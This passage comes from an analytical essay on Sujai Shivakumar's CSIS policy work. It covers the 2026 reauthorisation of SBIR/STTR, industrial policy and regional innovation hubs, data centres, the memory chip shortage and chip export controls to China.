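Critics call firms that depend on such awards "SBIR mills". Senator Joni Ernst, who chaired the committee, argued that big winners were crowding out real small businesses. She wanted a lifetime limit of $75 million per company, tighter limits on applications and a large cut to STTR. Senator Ed Markey, the committee's senior Democrat, opposed the bill and wanted to extend the programmes unchanged for a year while the two sides negotiated.

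A Massachusetts senator told the Senate that 60 percent of winners in the previous five years were first-time winners, according to the Congressional Record. That figure counts firms rather than awards, so a minority of experienced firms could still have won most of the awards. Concentration varies by agency. In the 2016 report, the top 20 winners had 7.7 percent of Phase I awards at the Energy Department and 14.4 percent at the Defense Department.

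Cohen, Feldman and Stern defend repeat winners as a reserve of engineering skill in fields where private demand is uncertain. The argument is plausible in defence, where a firm has to learn how the Pentagon buys and may have no other customer. Howell's evidence that awards to frequent winners displace private money is the best reason to worry, but it does not measure the value of having such a firm available. A single lifetime limit on awards would treat useful specialists the same as firms that win grants but produce little. Checking what each firm delivered would be fairer, though the agencies would need the outcome data that the Academies have been asking them to collect for years.

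The programmes' authority lapsed in October 2025 while the senators argued, and agencies stopped inviting new applications. Zhang reports in *Congress Passes Small Business Research Reauthorization* (2026) that some firms were "running on fumes" by March. The Senate passed a compromise by voice vote that month and the House approved it by 345 to 41, according to IEDC's *Federal Policy Update* (2026). President Trump signed it on 13 April, extending both programmes to 30 September 2031.

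Congress kept the 3.2 and 0.45 percent shares and dropped the lifetime limit and the STTR cut. It created awards of up to $30 million for firms that have already won a Phase II award and can match the money dollar for dollar. These awards favour experienced firms, although the matching money must come from new private capital or federal sources outside the two programmes.

The new security rules only partly follow Shivakumar's advice. They require agencies to examine applicants' foreign ties, reject applicants that pose certain risks, and tell them why. The provisions that the Congressional Research Service describes concern screening firms, whereas he had mainly asked for help protecting them.

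From fiscal year 2027, agencies must also limit how many proposals a firm can submit. Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes this as an attempt to address the mills. But each agency can choose whether the limit applies per year, per solicitation or per topic. Erin Neal, a lobbyist for firms with Defense Department and NASA awards, told Zhang that a yearly limit could put some companies out of business, since they may submit seven or eight proposals to win one or two. Senior defence officials have indicated that they will set limits by topic, which Neal says is consistent with the current system. The new rule may therefore change little for repeat winners at the Defense Department, which has the largest programme.

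## Policy analysis at CSIS: industrial policy, chips and AI infrastructure

At CSIS, Shivakumar was free to ask whether a programme should exist at all, which the Academies' SBIR committee could not do. He has argued that the government should spend more on research and also help with what comes after it, including pilot factories, trained workers and first customers. He therefore supports industrial policy, meaning government action to build up chosen industries or technologies.

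### The case for spending more

Shivakumar outlined his argument in *Prime The Innovation System* (2023). He argued that countries now compete mainly through innovation. China is catching up, and the United States has become worse at inventing, refining and producing new high-tech goods, so it can't take its lead for granted. He concluded that the United States needs large, sustained investment under a long-term technology strategy.

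In June 2024 Shivakumar, Wessner and Thomas Howell argued for research funding in *Investing in Science and Technology*. They called the challenge to American leadership the most serious since the Second World War and blamed Congress for failing to appreciate it. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 subsidised chip factories in the United States and authorised a large increase in research spending. But an authorisation only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money separately. It failed to do so for the largest part of the act, and it cut the 2024 budgets of important science agencies in the same week that China announced a 10 percent rise in public research spending.

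Asia Business Daily's *US Think Tank Warning*, a news story on the report, gives more of the figures. Federal research spending fell from 1.9 percent of GDP in 1964 to less than 0.7 percent. Between 2010 and 2019, the US share of global research spending, public and private, fell from 29 to 27 percent, while China's rose from 15 to 22 percent.

These numbers are less alarming than the authors' language. China gained seven points and the United States lost two, so other countries lost most of the share that China gained. The 1964 figure dates from the space race and leaves out companies, which now pay for far more American research than they did then. The decline in federal funding still matters, because companies tend to neglect basic research whose benefits they can't keep.

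In *The United States Cannot Win the Twenty-First-Century Innovation Race*, Shivakumar and Heng argue that bigger science budgets would not be enough, because money for research is not the only problem. American policy used to assume that markets would supply advanced skills, that investors would pay to scale up new technologies, and that American factories would turn American research into products. In their view, these assumptions fail when other governments back their own firms and companies abroad can quickly commercialise ideas from American laboratories. The government would therefore have to support training and production as well as science.

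Shivakumar presented *Securing the U.S. Innovation System*, his testimony on small manufacturers, to a Senate Commerce subcommittee on 13 December 2022. According to CSIS, he also testified to the Joint Economic Committee on strengthening manufacturing for national security and economic leadership.

Many economists accept that markets underfund research but doubt that officials can tell which industries deserve support. Officials are spending other people's money, and the firms with the most to gain will lobby hardest. Shivakumar and Heng's point about foreign subsidies is a reason to expect markets to go wrong, but it doesn't show that Washington would choose better. In *Tech Edge* (2026), Shivakumar and a large group of CSIS colleagues avoid this choice by recommending that the United States compete across the full range of technologies. That lowers the risk of backing the wrong one but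 leaves less of a limited budget for each.

President Trump had a different objection to the CHIPS Act. In March 2025 he called on Congress to get rid of it, arguing that tariffs would bring chip factories to the United States without subsidies. Tariffs might do that, but they would also raise costs for American firms that buy imported chips. Later that year the government went beyond subsidies and took a 10 percent stake in Intel.

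### Regional networks

*The Role of Regional Networks in Twenty-First-Century Industrial Policy*, a commentary Shivakumar published on 3 August 2026 while still director of RAI, describes how he thinks the federal programmes should fit together. He argues that American policy is moving away from research managed in Washington and towards regional networks of universities, firms, laboratories and factories. He welcomes the change, and cites a July 2026 report to President Trump by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, which calls for more regional hubs and for letting localities compete.

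| Programme | What it supports | Money, as Shivakumar gives it |
|---|---|---|
| SBIR and STTR | Early research in small firms | About $4 billion a year |
| Regional Innovation Engines, run by NSF | Regional coalitions that turn research into commercial technology | Up to $160 million each over ten years |
| Manufacturing USA, led by NIST | Institutes that help firms move from pilot to full production | No figure |
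| Tech Hubs, run by the Economic Development Administration | Regional groups that commercialise and manufacture technology | $169 million for six hubs in July 2026 |

Ideally, a firm would start with an SBIR award, join a research partnership at an Engine, test its process on a Manufacturing USA pilot line, and reach commercial production with help from a Tech Hub, all in the same region. The Manufacturing Extension Partnership would help established local manufacturers adopt the new methods.

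Shivakumar concedes that this is far from how things work now. A firm can win several SBIR grants, build a prototype and still fail because it can't find a pilot line or a first large customer. He cites quantum technology as a field with good prototypes and few buyers. He thinks the later stages get too little money. The imbalance may be worse than he suggests, since the Congressional Research Service put SBIR and STTR awards at about $5.1 billion in fiscal year 2022.

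His economic reason for wanting the factories nearby is that engineers who work close to a production line catch design flaws early and learn things that are hard to write down. If the line moves abroad, the country gradually loses that knowledge and some of its ability to design the next product. China produced 29 percent of the world's manufacturing output in 2023, nearly 12 percentage points more than the United States.

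The argument is plausible for many products, but Nvidia is a counterexample. It designs its AI chips in California, has them made in Taiwan, and leads its industry. Shivakumar treats the economic and security arguments for domestic manufacturing as the same, but Nvidia has done very well commercially from an arrangement that could leave the United States short of chips in a war over Taiwan. The security argument is the stronger of the two, though it doesn't require making everything at home. *Expanding India's Role in the International Semiconductor Ecosystem* (Shivakumar, Tomoshige and Bean, 2026) presents India as a way to diversify a highly concentrated supply chain.

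Shivakumar calls the regional system "polycentric", Vincent Ostrom's word. He traces the idea to economic research on technology clusters and to an older strain of American political thought, but names neither Vincent nor Elinor Ostrom. In the system he describes, Washington provides shared standards and matching funds, and the regions come up with the ideas. He adds that a shock to one region would then do less damage to the whole system.

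Shivakumar acknowledges that scholars disagree about whether governments can design clusters, and answers that his approach strengthens what regions already have. But he also wants voters in Ohio, Arizona and Kansas to see benefits, so that Congress will keep paying for decades. These aims can conflict, because the region with the best laboratories may not be the one whose senators need persuading. Sceptical economists expect politicians to settle such conflicts in favour of votes.

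Shivakumar's best figure for the regional programmes is that the first group of Engines attracted more than $2 billion in matching commitments with $135 million of federal money, or about $15 for every federal dollar. But the commitments may not all be spent, and some partners may have planned to spend the money anyway. As in the SBIR reviews, there is no comparison with what would have happened without the federal money. Shivakumar himself asks for rigorous evaluation to find out which regional strategies fail.

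RAI's own work cannot supply that evaluation. Policy reports of this kind rest mainly on public statistics, other researchers' estimates, expert interviews and case studies. The programme's recent case studies, listed on CSIS's *Innovation Networks* page, include quantum technology in Colorado and Chicago. Both places already had something to build on, so studying them can show how a cluster works but not how often governments try to start one and fail.

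NSF has also given CSIS a grant to study how large increases in public investment affect supply chains and competitiveness. The study uses indicators, expert opinion and case studies. Readers should know about the grant because NSF runs the Engines programme that Shivakumar praises, although it doesn't make his account wrong.

### Data centres

Shivakumar's published work on AI covers chips, memory, electricity and trade, but not AI safety or alignment. The fullest piece is *Powering Innovation*, a report on data centres that he and Shruti Sharma, RAI's programme manager, published on 11 August 2026. They compare computing power to electricity in the twentieth century, as something nearly every industry will need. They also want data centres located in the United States, where sensitive data and important AI systems would stay under American law.

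Critics say data centres get generous tax breaks and create few permanent jobs. Shivakumar and Sharma largely accept the point about jobs. A typical large data centre supports up to 1,500 workers during construction but only a little over 50 permanent jobs. Each permanent job may support another 3.5 in the region, which would bring the lasting total to about 225. They estimate that data centres contribute 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion a year to Virginia's economy, but much of that comes from construction and would shrink if building slowed.

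Tax revenue is a better argument. A $1 billion data centre typically pays $8 million to $26 million a year in state and local taxes once it is mature, even after common incentives. In some parts of Virginia, data centres provide up to 31 percent of local government revenue. This money can make a real difference to a small county's schools, although a state wastes money if it gives a tax break to a company that would have come anyway.

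The claim that data centres can anchor regional innovation is the weakest part of the report. A start-up in Ohio can rent computing power from a data centre in Virginia, so having one next door gives it little advantage unless the owner sets some capacity aside. Shivakumar and Sharma seem to recognise this. They say local access to computing should expand "where feasible", and they want developers to share capacity with universities, community colleges and start-ups. Without such agreements, a data centre may help the national economy but do little for innovation in its host town.

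On water, they rely on the difference between average and efficient facilities. The industry average is about 1.8 litres for every kilowatt-hour that the computers use, while the best facilities use less than 0.2. A data centre whose computers draw 100 megawatts all year would use about 1.6 billion litres at the average rate and about 175 million at 0.2, so the choice of cooling system matters a great deal. But a particular developer may not build a facility that efficient, and total water use can rise even as each facility becomes more efficient.

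Electricity is a harder problem. Data centres used about 4 percent of American power in 2023 and could use up to 9 percent by 2030, according to an Electric Power Research Institute estimate that the two authors cite. They note that technology companies have helped finance more than 70 gigawatts of clean energy worldwide, but admit that the grid will still have to grow.

They make four recommendations:

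- build on former industrial sites, federal land and places that already have power and fibre connections;
- tie tax incentives to measurable local benefits, such as training and local hiring;
- invest public money in the grid, broadband and training, since AI infrastructure may need 63,000 to more than 140,000 extra skilled trade workers;
- connect new computing capacity to universities, national laboratories and local industry.

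The third is the most contentious, because it leaves open who pays for the new power lines. By contrast, the America First Policy Institute's *Powering America's Future with Affordable, Reliable Electricity* proposes that data centres build, bring or buy their own power and pay for the infrastructure that serves them, so that households don't. Shivakumar and Sharma justify public support by the wider benefits that developers can't capture. That may justify public spending on training or on a line that many customers will share, but it is a poor reason to pay for a line that serves one very profitable company.

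CSIS says it paid for the report from general support, without direct sponsorship. It printed the same statement with *Investing in Science and Technology*.

### The memory shortage

Data centres also compete with other industries for memory chips. An AI processor can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so manufacturers stack layers of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, and put the stacks in the same package as the processor. These stacks are called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). *Total Recall*, a report by the investment bank William Blair, says HBM's connection is 16 times as wide as a traditional memory channel. The newest version, HBM4, has 2,048 data lines, each carrying more than 11 gigabits a second, so a single stack can deliver roughly 2.8 terabytes a second.

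Shivakumar, Wessner and Thomas Howell published *Beyond the Memory Cycle* on 17 September 2026. They argue that AI companies' demand for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is causing shortages in other industries and raises questions about the resilience of American supply chains. They also warn of a possible glut later.

According to other CSIS work, the shortage is spreading partly because manufacturers are shifting production from ordinary DRAM to HBM, which earns them more. The South Korean company SK Hynix has shifted furthest, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. It plans new plants in South Korea and the United States, with some CHIPS Act money, but they are unlikely to relieve the shortage before late 2027.

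Companies disagree about what the government should do. An industry coalition asked the Trump administration for urgent action in June 2026, as higher prices threatened carmakers and the medical and telecommunications industries (Uko, 2026, *Industry coalition urges Trump administration to take urgent action*). A month later, chipmakers asked the White House to avoid broad intervention in the memory market (Deutscher, 2026, *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions*). The chipmakers have a financial interest in this advice because they profit from the shortage.

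They may still be right. Investors already worry that the factories now being built will produce too much, and Wang (2026) reports that the memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028. A subsidy that Congress approves today could pay for chips that reach the market just as prices collapse. The government might still want domestic memory plants for security, but it should expect to keep supporting them when prices are low.

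### Export controls on chips

Export controls forbid companies to sell certain goods to certain buyers abroad without a government licence. In October 2022 the Commerce Department applied them to sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them, partly to hold back Chinese AI and supercomputing. The controls also cover many goods made outside the United States with American technology or software, as CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* explains.

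Shivakumar's position has been fairly steady. He, Wessner and Howell argue in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (21 September 2026) that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead. They recommend a narrower set of restrictions together with sustained investment in American innovation.

The reasoning goes back to *Balancing the Ledger*, a 2024 assessment in which Shivakumar and colleagues found that chip export controls had limited China's access to equipment for making the next generation of chips. But the controls had also reduced American firms' sales in China, which help pay for research, while China was spending more on its own industry. In a commentary of 24 March 2026, *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, the three regular co-authors went further, writing that the controls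 had made limited progress towards their goals and had "clearly accelerated" China's drive for self-reliance.

"Clearly" is too strong, because China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, as the authors acknowledge, and nobody can observe how fast it would have moved without the controls. A Chinese company that can't buy American equipment would plausibly buy from a local supplier and help that supplier improve, but it's uncertain how much of the spending would have happened anyway.

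Supporters of tighter controls also dispute the argument about lost sales. In CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a written debate, the defender of controls accepts that they cost American firms money but argues that the firms' position relative to foreign rivals matters more. If Japanese or Dutch companies can't sell to China either, the lost revenue doesn't put American firms at a disadvantage to them. This is a good answer where allies cooperate, but it does not cover Chinese rivals, who gain a protected home market.

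The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, adds that controls raise China's costs and slow its military use of AI without reducing the use of American AI elsewhere (FDD, 2025). Emily Harding, another CSIS expert, has questioned the case for selling chips to China. She said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had obtained and copied leading technology, and that some policymakers felt misled by the argument that chip sales would hold back China's own industry (EconoTimes, *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*, 2026). If China will pursue self-reliance whether or not it can buy American chips, selling them earns the United States revenue but does not delay China's progress toward making its own.

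That month the Commerce Department tightened the rules by issuing a regulation to restrict remote access to advanced chips. Such access lets a Chinese company rent chips in a data centre abroad and use their computing power without importing the hardware. In *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, Kurland (2026) and other CSIS experts discuss what the regulation means for industry and for competition with China.

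By Shivakumar's reasoning, such a rule can at most delay China, and the value of a delay depends on how AI develops. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, puts recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, at the center of the debate over controls. If a lead compounds in this way, holding China back by a year could matter far more than the lost chip sales. Otherwise, China has time to catch up, and the case for putting more of the effort into American research and manufacturing is much stronger.
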